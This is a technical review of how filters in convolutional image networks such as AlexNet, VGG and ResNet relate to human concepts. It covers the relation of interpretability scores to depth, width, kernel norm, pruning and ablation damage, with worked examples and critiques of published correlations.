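The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first and last layer of each network, so the curve doesn't cover the layer that corresponds to AlexNet's conv1. An earlier study with human participants, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also avoided the very first convolutional layers, because researchers can interpret those filters more directly by looking at their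 parameters.

Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and MIS for convolutional and linear layers. They sorted the layers by depth, divided them into 30 groups of equal size and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between layers at the same depth, leaving mostly the trend. The correlation across ungrouped layers was only 0.38. Depth therefore accounts for 72% (0.85²) of the variation among the 30 averages but only 14% (0.38²) of the variation among layers.

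For single filters the link must be weaker still, because filters in the same layer also differ from each other. If each layer counts in proportion to its number of filters, the relation is

r for filters = r for layers · (spread of layer averages / spread of filters)

where "spread" means standard deviation. With invented spreads of 0.03 for the layer averages and 0.08 for the filters, a correlation of 0.38 across layers becomes 0.14 across filters. Knowing how deep a filter is would then be of little help in predicting its score. A single coefficient also hides the shape of the curve, which falls at both ends and rises in between.

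The correlation was close to zero in layers that apply group normalisation, a way of rescaling activations, even with averaged groups.

Another weakness of the test on which the MIS is based is that people can find the right answer by ruling out the new image that resembles the weak examples, without understanding what activates the filter. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave people a version of the test that replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the filter's ranking, which contain little information about the filter. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a newer type of network called a vision transformer.

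The MIS formula also compares the new images with the weak examples, so the same shortcut could raise the MIS. Colin and colleagues measured one baseline per network, not one per layer. If the baseline also varies with depth, part of the MIS curve could reflect how easy it is to rule out the wrong image.

All of this evidence concerns only the interpretability score, not its relation to weight. A layer's average score and the correlation between score and weight can change independently. For example, adding 0.05 to every filter's score would raise the average but leave the correlation unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare the MIS with concept weights, so their curve neither supports nor contradicts the AlexNet trend.

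### Changes during training

The differences between layers also depend on how long a network has trained. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. The average MIS rose to about 0.93 during the first pass and then declined. Most of the initial gain came from the later layers, while the early layers did not improve at first. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and then replaces them with complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

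Bau and colleagues found no such replacement in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 batches of 256 images, roughly one pass over the 2.4 million training pictures. The filters did not start as texture or material detectors. The two results come from different networks and measures, and a filter can become a better match for "dog" while the images that activate it become harder to predict. The correlation between weight and overlap could therefore show a different trend across layers partway through training than at the end.

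### Depth or width

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* points out that convolutional networks usually have more filters in their later layers. An effect of depth can therefore be partly an effect of the number of filters.

Wider layers may be easier to interpret because they have more filters. If a layer has to represent more features than it has filters, some filters must respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found that wider layers had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers. But this figure comes from only five group averages, and the correlation across ungrouped layers was 0.26. They note that depth could explain some of the correlation.

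Bau and colleagues tripled the number of filters in AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 without changing the layer's depth. The layer gained many more concept detectors, while the network's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. However, they also removed fully connected layers after conv5 and averaged each activation map, so the added width may not explain the whole gain. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 filters, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts detected. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes doesn't require more.

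Width therefore complicates comparisons between layers, because it may make filters easier to interpret and it lowers the correlation needed for significance. In AlexNet the widest layer is conv3, in the middle of the network, so comparing conv3 with conv5, using the same number of filters from each, would test the effect of depth better than the rise from conv1 does.

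## Are filters with large weights of their own easier to interpret?

A search found no study that tests this directly by correlating each filter's kernel norm with its overlap score. The kernel norm is the summed absolute size of a filter's parameters, so unlike a concept weight, it is a property of the network itself. Most of the indirect evidence comes from pruning, or removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. That evidence shows no sign of a strong link, but a moderate one could easily go undetected.

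### Why engineers prune small filters

*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) made the kernel norm a popular pruning criterion. All filters in a layer have the same inputs and the same number of parameters, so a filter with smaller parameters tends to produce a weaker activation map, which should add little to the next layer. The method sorts a layer's filters by kernel norm and deletes those with the lowest norms, along with their maps and the next layer's weights for those maps.

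They tried this on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Removing half the filters in the first layer and in the last six cut computation by 34% and parameters by 64%, and after retraining the error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. In most layers, removing the smallest filters did less harm than removing random ones, while removing the largest quickly ruined the network's accuracy.

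In this network, a filter's kernel norm was a rough guide to how much accuracy depended on it. The link is less stable elsewhere. *Shannon observables* reports a 2025 comparison in which the correlation between a neuron's norm and the damage from removing it was positive in some layers and negative in others. Li and colleagues did not check whether filters with large norms matched human concepts better than those with small norms.

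### One network, many possible norms

Which pattern a filter detects depends on the ratios between its parameters. Their overall size only sets how strong the response is. AlexNet passes each response through a ReLU, the operation that replaces negative totals with zero, and for any positive constant c

ReLU(c · x) = c · ReLU(x)

The invented dog's-head filter has a kernel norm of 20. Multiplying its parameters and its added constant by 3 raises the norm to 60 and triples every value in its activation map, so a response of 2 becomes 6. If a filter in the next layer multiplied that response by 0.3, dividing this weight by 3 gives 0.1, and the contribution is still 0.6. Dividing all the next layer's weights for the dog's-head filter by 3 leaves the network's output unchanged for every picture. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof for fully connected networks,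 and the same algebra applies to filters. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this also works with pooling, because the largest of several tripled values is three times the original largest value.

The overlap score doesn't change either. Bau and colleagues set each filter's threshold from its own responses, so the threshold also triples and the mask covers the same pixels. The machine interpretability score (MIS) depends on which images activate the filter most and least, and their order stays the same. The concept weights from Net2Vec's locating probes also stay the same, because the probes receive only the ones and zeros.

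Each filter can have its own constant, so someone could give the filters almost any set of norms. Here are three invented filters from one layer:

| Filter | IoU | Norm after training | Multiply its parameters by | New norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| B | 0.05 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 0.01 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |

The correlation between norm and IoU is −0.95 before the change and 0.98 after it, yet both versions of the network produce the same output for every picture. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) similarly notes that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of units by how much their activations vary.

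### How training sets the norm

This argument shows that norm and IoU need not be related, but they could still be related in trained networks, because training doesn't set the constants at random.

Most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. Write U for the sum of a filter's own squared parameters and V for the sum of the next layer's squared weights for that filter. Multiplying the filter by c changes their combined penalty from U + V to

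c² · U + V / c²

The penalty is smallest when its two terms, U and V, are equal. If U is 16 and V is 1, the penalty is 17, but halving the filter's parameters and doubling the next layer's weights lowers it to 4 + 4 = 8 without changing what the network does. Weight decay therefore pushes a filter to have large parameters only if the next layer also gives it large weights. That could explain why the kernel norm is useful for pruning, but it gives no particular reason to expect filters with large weights to match human concepts.

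Research on language models hints at a connection between large weights and interpretability. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons with close counterparts in separately trained copies of a model and found that they typically had large weight norms for their layer. It infers that these neurons are important, since weight decay would otherwise have shrunk their weights. But a neuron can recur in every copy without matching a concept that a person could name.

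Without weight decay, the scale at the start of training can have a lasting effect. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling preserves the network's function but changes how fast the two sets of weights are updated. In the example with c = 3, the filter's own parameters triple and their gradient shrinks to a third. Relative to their size, they therefore change nine times more slowly in plain gradient descent, while the next layer's weights for the filter change nine times faster. As a result, two networks with identical outputs at the start can end up with different norms and different filters.

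### Batch normalisation

Many networks after AlexNet include batch normalisation, which makes the kernel norm even harder to interpret. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of a filter's responses and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Suppose a filter's responses have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. A response of 10 becomes (10 − 2) / 4 = 2. Tripling all the filter's parameters changes the calculation to (30 − 6) / 12, which is also 2, so the next layer's weights don't need to change.

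Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, used this to challenge the idea that small filters carry less information. They proposed pruning by γ, which is easier to compare between filters because it multiplies a response of standard size. But they point out that γ doesn't uniquely measure strength either, since a network can have a larger γ and correspondingly smaller weights in the next layer without changing its output.

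Li and colleagues' VGG-16 also had batch normalisation after every convolutional layer. This would have rescaled the weak responses of filters with small weights to a standard size before they reached the next layer, so the original reason for pruning those filters doesn't really apply. Pruning them still worked, so the norms must have reflected something about how training had affected the filters.

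In some layers, the filters' norms hardly differ. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) found that the norms spanned only about 0.3 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-110, compared with 1.7 in the first. It argues that when norms are this close, no sensible threshold separates important filters from the rest.

### Do pruned networks keep their concept detectors?

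If small parameters especially help or hinder filters in matching concepts, removing them should change the number of filters that match one. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining parameters, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. After each round, they applied Network Dissection to the 2,048 filters in the last group of layers, counting a filter as interpretable if its IoU with a concept exceeded 0.05.

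In all three networks, the number of interpretable filters held steady until only 16.8% of the parameters remained, after eight rounds of pruning. It then declined gradually, starting at about the same point as accuracy. With 89% of the parameters gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable filters still passed the cut-off, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So a little over half kept their original concept, even though the networks had been retrained almost from the beginning.

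A filter's small parameters can make up much of its kernel norm. If the parameters follow a bell curve around zero, removing all but the largest 16.8% would cut the norm by about 61%, though retraining may then enlarge the ones that remain. A filter can apparently lose much of its norm this way and still match a concept. But this kind of pruning can shrink all the filters in a layer together, and the experiment didn't test whether the larger filters had higher scores.

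von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used the MIS instead of IoU. They pruned GoogLeNet in three ways: by removing single parameters, whole filters, or some of the filters' input channels. The correlation between the share of the network they removed and its average MIS was 0.092, which they did not consider significant. Some of their networks had not been retrained after pruning and were guessing almost at random, with an accuracy of about 0.1% over 1,000 classes, yet their MIS was still high. One explanation they suggest is that a filter that responds only to colour is easy to predict even if it's useless for naming objects.

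Two studies of other kinds of interpretability found more of an effect:

- Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. They extracted the concepts that the network used for "parachute" and judged them by eye. The concepts stayed coherent with 10% to 20% of the parameters removed, but from 30% they increasingly mixed parachutes with water, text and unrelated textures. Accuracy hardly moved, at 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% with 70% removed.
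- Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned two ResNets and two vision transformers. They produced heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, and measured how much of the heat fell on the labelled object. Both accuracy and this score improved with 15% of the parameters removed from ResNet-18 and 25.8% from ResNet-50. One transformer, ViT-B-32, had no such point.

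Neither result contradicts Frankle and Bau's. A concept extracted for "parachute" combines many filters' activations, and a heat map describes the whole network's prediction. Either can get better or worse while the number of filters that match a labelled concept stays the same.

### What a comparison of whole networks can miss

Removing whole filters comes closest to testing the kernel norm. If filters with small norms were harder to interpret, deleting them should raise the average MIS of those that remain, but only slightly. Suppose norm and MIS have a correlation of 0.3 within a layer, both are normally distributed, and MIS has a standard deviation of 0.08. The half of the filters with the largest norms would then have an average MIS only 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.08 ≈ 0.02 above the layer's average, since the top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. A difference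 of 0.02 would be hard to see among networks that also differ in their pruning and retraining.

Retraining can also change what a filter responds to. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning*, pruned a VGG-16 by kernel norm and followed four of the surviving filters through retraining. For each filter, they generated the image that activated it most strongly. Most of these images changed dramatically, and one went from a cat to a deer. The average score of a retrained network is therefore weak evidence of how interpretable its filters were before retraining.

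Frankle and Bau kept every filter in place, so they could not observe this kind of selection. They say that deleting whole filters might give a completely different result. The network might become less interpretable because it has less capacity, or it might keep its concept detectors and lose only unnecessary filters.

### The largest single parameters

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind pruning at the finer scale of single parameters, which they call "neurons". They used LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with pictures from CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet.

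First, they set parameters to zero one at a time and ranked them by how far accuracy fell. The top 10% of parameters by absolute value and the top 10% by accuracy loss overlapped by only about 25%. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so size carries some information about importance, but choosing the largest parameters would miss about three quarters of those that matter most by this test.

The ranking by accuracy is noisy. With 6,000 test pictures, accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points, so most of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters must tie or nearly tie. This noise pulls the overlap down towards 10%. Chen and colleagues consider the ranking most reliable for small networks such as LeNet. In an extra experiment with a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices, the overlap was 42%.

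They then changed a tenth of the parameters at once. Adding the same constant to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's parameters lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points. The same change cost 15 points for the next tenth, 1 point for the smallest tenth, and 6 points for a random tenth. Large parameters matter much more as a group than the one-at-a-time test suggests. (Multiplying the parameters had an even more lopsided effect, but multiplication changes large parameters by more to begin with.)

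In the last test, they set a group of parameters to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training images. Without the largest tenth of the parameters, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. When they divided that tenth into narrower bands, losing a band near the top 0.1% caused nearly all the lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing any other band.

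Batch normalisation might explain this narrow band. Chen and colleagues describe ranking the weights inside filters, but common software also stores batch normalisation's multipliers (γ) under the name "weight". These multipliers typically start at 1, far above most filter parameters, and make up about 0.04% of the parameters in ResNet-18 and 0.11% in ResNet-50. If the ranking included them, removing the band would have switched off whole filters, and retraining could not have switched them back on. The accuracy of LeNet-5, which has no batch normalisation in its standard form, stayed above guessing. This conjecture would be easy to check.

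These results are about individual parameters, not whole filters. A filter can have one of the largest parameters in the network and still have a low kernel norm, because the norm adds up thousands of values. Chen and colleagues also ranked parameters across all layers, while kernel norms are comparable only within a layer. And they measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether large parameters help a filter match a concept.

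### The missing experiment

Qin and colleagues came closest to comparing each filter's norm with its meaning. They sorted the generated images for one late layer of VGG-16 by kernel norm. Several of the large filters had nearly the same image, while some of the small ones had unique images. When they grouped filters with similar images and pruned the duplicates, accuracy fell more slowly than with pruning by norm. This suggests that small filters can detect something recognisable, but Qin and colleagues judged the images by eye and computed no overlap scores or correlations.

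A direct test would be much simpler than the one Fong and Vedaldi ran, because it needs no probes. A researcher would compute each AlexNet filter's kernel norm and its highest IoU with any concept in Broden, then plot and correlate the two measures within each layer. If they were unrelated, the correlation in a layer of 256 filters would usually fall between −0.12 and 0.12, so even a modest link should be detectable.

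The MIS version may be even easier. Zimmermann and colleagues have already computed the scores, and almost all of their networks come from timm, a public library of trained models. Only the kernel norms still need to be calculated, which requires no images.

The researcher should leave out filters that never respond to any picture. Weight decay shrinks their parameters towards zero and their IoU is also zero, so a few of them could produce a positive correlation on their own. In networks with batch normalisation, the researcher should first multiply each filter's parameters by γ and divide them by the standard deviation of its responses, which gives the strength that reaches the ReLU. The researcher should also repeat the analysis with the filter's norm multiplied by the norm of the next layer's weights for it. Rescaling that triples one norm divides the other by three, so their product stays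 the same. If the plain norm correlated with IoU but the product didn't, the correlation would probably reflect how training had divided the scale between the two layers.

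## Does removing a filter that matches a concept do more damage?

In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, removing a filter that matched a concept well tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing other filters did, but it tended to reduce accuracy more on the class most affected. Some removal studies measured only overall accuracy, which is one reason published results seem to conflict on whether such filters matter.

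### Overall accuracy and the worst-hit class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and, separately, on Places, a collection of 1.6 million pictures in 365 scene classes such as "bedroom" and "waterfall". They then switched off filters one at a time, without retraining the networks.

One conv5 filter in the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on the class "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

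Every class has the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Youth hostels and bedrooms therefore account for about half of the 0.2-point drop. A filter whose removal caused a 0.2-point drop in every class would have the same overall effect without being important to any one class.

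Other filters behaved like the bed filter. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single filter never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the conv5 filters, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest loss was 50 points, for the class "waterfall", when they removed a filter that responds to waterfalls. In the ImageNet version, removing a filter that responds to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". A few classes gained slightly from each removal, but they had no obvious connection to what the filter detected.

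The largest class drop is the worst of 365 results, so some of it can be due to chance. Suppose removing a filter changed the network's answers on 4% of the pictures at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. A Places class has 200 test pictures, so it would lose about four right answers and gain about four. The net change in accuracy would vary by about 1.4 points between classes, and the worst-hit of the 365 would typically lose about 4 points. Losses of 15 or 23 points are far too large to arise this way. ImageNet results are noisier because each class has only 50 test pictures, so one picture changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

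### The case that selective filters don't matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the filters that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the filter's average response to its preferred class and μ_rest is its average response to all the other classes. For a convolutional filter, the response to a picture is the average of its activation map. A filter that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

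They tested three networks: a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set each unit's activity to zero and recorded how much the loss on test pictures rose. (They also tried replacing the activity with its average value, which one might expect to be gentler, but in the CIFAR-10 networks it did more damage. A filter that is silent on most of the picture may simply have zero as its most normal value.)

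Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, Spearman's correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to be less important. In the ResNet-50, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

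The −0.428 correlation may reflect differences between layers. In all three networks, removing filters from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones, and selectivity increased with depth. Combining the layers would therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed none. Most filters that match objects are in the later layers, so the lack of a relationship there is the more relevant result for them.

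They also compared class selectivity with the kernel norm, which pruning studies use to predict a filter's importance. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. This is close to the missing comparison between kernel norm and overlap score, but class selectivity and overlap are different measures.

A filter can match a concept perfectly and still have only moderate class selectivity. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are furry animals (cats, deer, dogs and horses). Suppose a fur detector has an average response of 1.0 to each of those four classes and 0.1 to each of the other six. If one furry class is taken as the preferred class, the average response to the other nine is (3 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.4, so the selectivity is (1.0 − 0.4) / (1.0 + 0.4) = 0.43. A truck detector with a response of 1.0 to trucks and 0.1 to every other class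 has a selectivity of (1.0 − 0.1) / (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.82. The fur detector scores about half as much only because several classes share fur.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that units highly selective for classes might even harm a network, and that studying such units to understand the network could be misleading. But they noted that they hadn't measured selectivity for features, so the conclusion might not apply to features. Some evidence suggests it doesn't apply to simple ones. Ukita (2018) found that removing filters tuned to edges of a particular orientation did more damage than removing less tuned filters.

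### The correlations with overlap

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with both kinds of damage and several properties of each filter, including its highest IoU with any concept, its class selectivity, its kernel norm and its class correlation. Class correlation is the correlation between a filter's response and the probability that the network assigns to a class.

The signs of their correlations are easy to misread. They count a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so a filter that costs a class 15 points has a value of −15. A negative correlation then means that filters with more of a property do *more* damage. In plain terms, the results for the Places AlexNet were:

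| A filter with a higher... | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score (IoU) | tends to be smaller | tends to be larger |
| Class selectivity | tends to be smaller | tends to be larger, with a particularly strong link |
| Class correlation | tends to be smaller | tends to be larger, with a particularly strong link |
| Kernel norm | tends to be larger | tends to be larger |

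The first column of results matches Morcos and colleagues' finding that a selective filter is, if anything, less important to the network's overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues disagree with their conclusion because of the second column. A filter that contributes a lot to three classes and nothing to the other 362 is worth understanding, even though removing it barely changes the average accuracy.

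IoU predicted the damage to the worst-hit class less well than class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to concept-matching filters spreading their contribution over many classes. A filter for trees, for example, could help with forests, parks, orchards and ski resorts, so removing it need not make accuracy collapse on any one of them. Class selectivity also has an advantage in this comparison, because the damage is measured on the same classes used to define selectivity.

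The correlations appear to combine filters from all layers, which makes them harder to interpret. IoU rises with depth. If early filters also matter more in this AlexNet, as they did in Morcos and colleagues' networks, the link between high IoU and low overall damage could be mostly a difference between layers, and it might not hold among the filters of conv5. Kernel norms have a similar problem because they are comparable only within a layer.

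Kernel norm was the only property associated with more damage of both kinds. This may be because filters with large parameters tend to respond strongly, so removing one changes more of the network's answers. That raises the overall damage and, by chance alone, the largest class drop. In the earlier example, random changes to 4% of the answers lowered the worst-hit class by about 4 points, and random changes to 16% would lower it by about 8. Part of the link between norm and class damage could therefore exist even if large filters are not specialised at all.

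### Predicting which class will suffer

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a filter's concepts predict which class it matters to most. A correlation with the size of the largest drop doesn't show this, because it would be the same even if removing a bed filter did the most damage to "waterfall".

Five AlexNets were trained on Places from different random starting points. Removing each conv5 filter separately showed which class lost the most accuracy without it. A simple classifier (logistic regression) was then fitted on the filters of three networks to predict that class from a filter's IoU scores with all the concepts. On the filters of the other two networks, it was right 38.67% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing among the 365 classes.

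This is strong evidence that concepts and class damage are connected, because the classifier had never seen a filter from the test networks. It must have learned rules that hold across separately trained networks, perhaps that filters that detect beds matter for recognizing bedrooms. It also had little to learn from, because three networks have 768 conv5 filters, or about two per class. Always guessing the most frequent worst-hit class would be a tougher baseline than random guessing, but the paper doesn't report it.

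The classifier was right 38.28% of the time with class correlation as the input and 38.08% with class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues say that concept alignment does best. However, the two networks together have 512 conv5 filters, so concept alignment gave 198 correct answers, class correlation 196 and class selectivity 195, which is effectively a tie. Averaging the three classifiers' predictions gave 200 correct answers, so the three properties seem to contain mostly the same information about which class a filter serves.

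### Filters against random directions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing *any* piece of a layer of this size would hurt a few classes badly. They rotated the layer's filters into random mixtures, as in Network Dissection, set one mixture to zero, rotated everything back and measured accuracy. They did this for conv5 of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet-18.

The worst-hit class lost less with random mixtures than with real filters. Overall accuracy also fell less, but there the difference was tiny.

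Rotating the filters into mixtures changes how the damage from removals is distributed, but not the total squared change in the layer's output. Suppose that at one position in a bedroom picture only the bed filter responds, with a strength of 8. Removing that filter changes the layer's output by 8. In a layer with 256 filters, a typical mixture contains about 1/16 of each, so removing one mixture changes the output by only about 0.5. But all 256 mixtures contain some of the bed response, so the squared changes over all 256 removals add up to 64 for mixtures as for filters. Removing a filter concentrates the damage on the pictures where that filter responds, while removing a mixture spreads it thinly over all pictures. The larger class drops for real filters mean that the pictures where a filter responds often belong to the same few classes.

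The result fits Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that a rotation destroys most of a layer's concept detectors. Real filters match concepts better than random mixtures do, and they matter more to particular classes. But this comparison doesn't show that, among real filters, the ones with higher IoU matter more.

### Removing several filters at once

Removing a single filter rarely ruins a network's accuracy on a class. Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 filters one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five removals and over 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen filters made almost no difference. They appear to have used the same pictures to choose the filters and to measure the damage, which would exaggerate the losses somewhat.

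In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this by ranking filters on training pictures and measuring the damage on separate ones. They removed filters from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, of a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

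The four filters that mattered most to "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed larger sets:

| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

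The scale makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the score averages the accuracy on ski resorts with the accuracy on everything else, and the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, then a score of 81.4% means the network recognised about 63% of the ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognised 28% after four filters were removed and 7% after twenty. The calculation doesn't work for the last row, because a network with only 20 filters left in that layer may well mistake many other scenes for ski resorts.

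The result for ski resorts was typical. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important filters lowered its score to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

These experiments first identify important filters and then look at what they detect. To relate importance to concept matching across the whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted how many classes each filter was among the top four for. With 365 classes, there are 1,460 such places, or nearly three per filter on average. Filters that were important to more classes had higher overlap scores than those important to one class or none.

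This seems to contradict the AlexNet result that removing filters with high IoU does less damage overall, since removing a filter that matters to many classes should affect the average. The two results could both hold for at least two reasons. Bau and colleagues looked at one late layer, while the AlexNet correlations seem to mix early and late ones. Also, a filter's rank doesn't show how much damage removing it does. If ten classes each have many useful filters, a filter can be in the top four for all ten, yet removing it may do very little damage to each.

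The size of the concept could also explain the VGG-16 result. Each filter's mask covers a fixed share of the total area (1% in this study), which keeps scores low for detectors of small or rare concepts. Large, common things such as trees also appear in more kinds of scene. A tree filter could therefore have a higher IoU than an airplane filter, and more classes that depend on it, without being a more accurate detector. The network's airplane filter had an IoU of only 0.09, yet applying a simple cut-off to its strongest response distinguished ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A fair test would compare filters whose concepts are about equally common.

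In another experiment, Bau and colleagues did choose filters by overlap, using a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the 512 filters of one layer by their IoU with trees and removed the top 20. The area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same, including parts that trees had been hiding. Overlap clearly picked out filters that matter to the concept here. But a generator's filters help to draw the picture, so a close match with trees is better evidence of a causal role there than in a classifier, where a filter can detect trees without later layers using its output.

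### Backup filters

Both kinds of damage can be misleading if several filters respond to the same concept. Suppose two filters respond to beds, each with a strength of 5, and the next layer recognises a bedroom whenever their sum is at least 4. Removing either filter leaves 5, so the network still recognises every bedroom. Removing both leaves 0, and it recognises none. Each filter therefore has a removal effect of zero when tested alone, even though the network needs at least one of them to recognise bedrooms.

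Removing filters one at a time could hide the importance of those with high IoU, because other filters that match the same concept may make up for the loss. In the VGG-16, more than one filter matched "airplane" and more than one matched "head". A filter that matches no concept may be the only one of its kind, in which case removing it would show its full importance.

*Understanding the Importance of Single Directions* (2018) examines this possibility by measuring how independent a unit's representation is of the others in its layer. A study that correlates IoU with removal effect could build on this by comparing only filters that are about equally independent.

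Training methods affect how many backups there are. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, so the network learns to work without them. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can do this by copying the information in one unit to several others, making just enough copies to withstand the dropout used in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with half of the conv5 filters switched off at each step, removing any one conv5 filter did much less damage to the worst-hit class. The number of filters there that matched a concept also fell sharply, which fits a link between class-specific damage and concept matching. In conv4, where they hadn't used dropout, removing single filters did more damage to particular classes than before.

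Batch normalisation has a similar but weaker effect. In Morcos and colleagues' networks, it lowered class selectivity and made the networks more robust to the removal of many filters. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, it reduced the damage that removing filters did to single classes. Networks that do well on new pictures also seem to depend less on single filters. Of 200 networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

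Removing filters in groups partly avoids this problem. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that a neuron's selectivity has little correlation with the damage from removing that neuron alone. It then removed neurons cumulatively, ordered by how much information each carries. According to Leavitt and Morcos, those results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

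A later study, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found a clearer effect from silencing groups of filters that prefer the same kind of picture. In one test, all the units that respond more to faces than to other things were silenced. The more strongly a category of pictures activated those units, the more the network's recognition of that category suffered, with a correlation of −0.61 (negative because losses are recorded as negative numbers). Silencing only the top 1% of face units in each layer gave −0.54. Silencing the face units in the first five layers also weakened the response to faces in the sixth, so face units in different layers seem to be connected. These units were chosen by their preferred category, not by IoU, but the experiment is a good model for one based on overlap scores, which could remove all the filters that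 match "dog" together and measure which classes suffer.

### Networks trained without selective filters

Removing a filter shows how much a finished network depends on it, but not whether the network had to develop that way. For example, two networks could recognise bedrooms equally well using different filters. In the first, one filter detects beds and the next layer gives it a large weight. In the second, the same evidence is spread over 20 filters, none of which outlines a bed. Removing the bed filter would ruin the first network's performance on bedrooms, because training adjusted the next layer to that filter. But the second network recognises bedrooms without a bed filter, so the task doesn't require one.

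Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training instead of removing filters afterwards. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average class selectivity)

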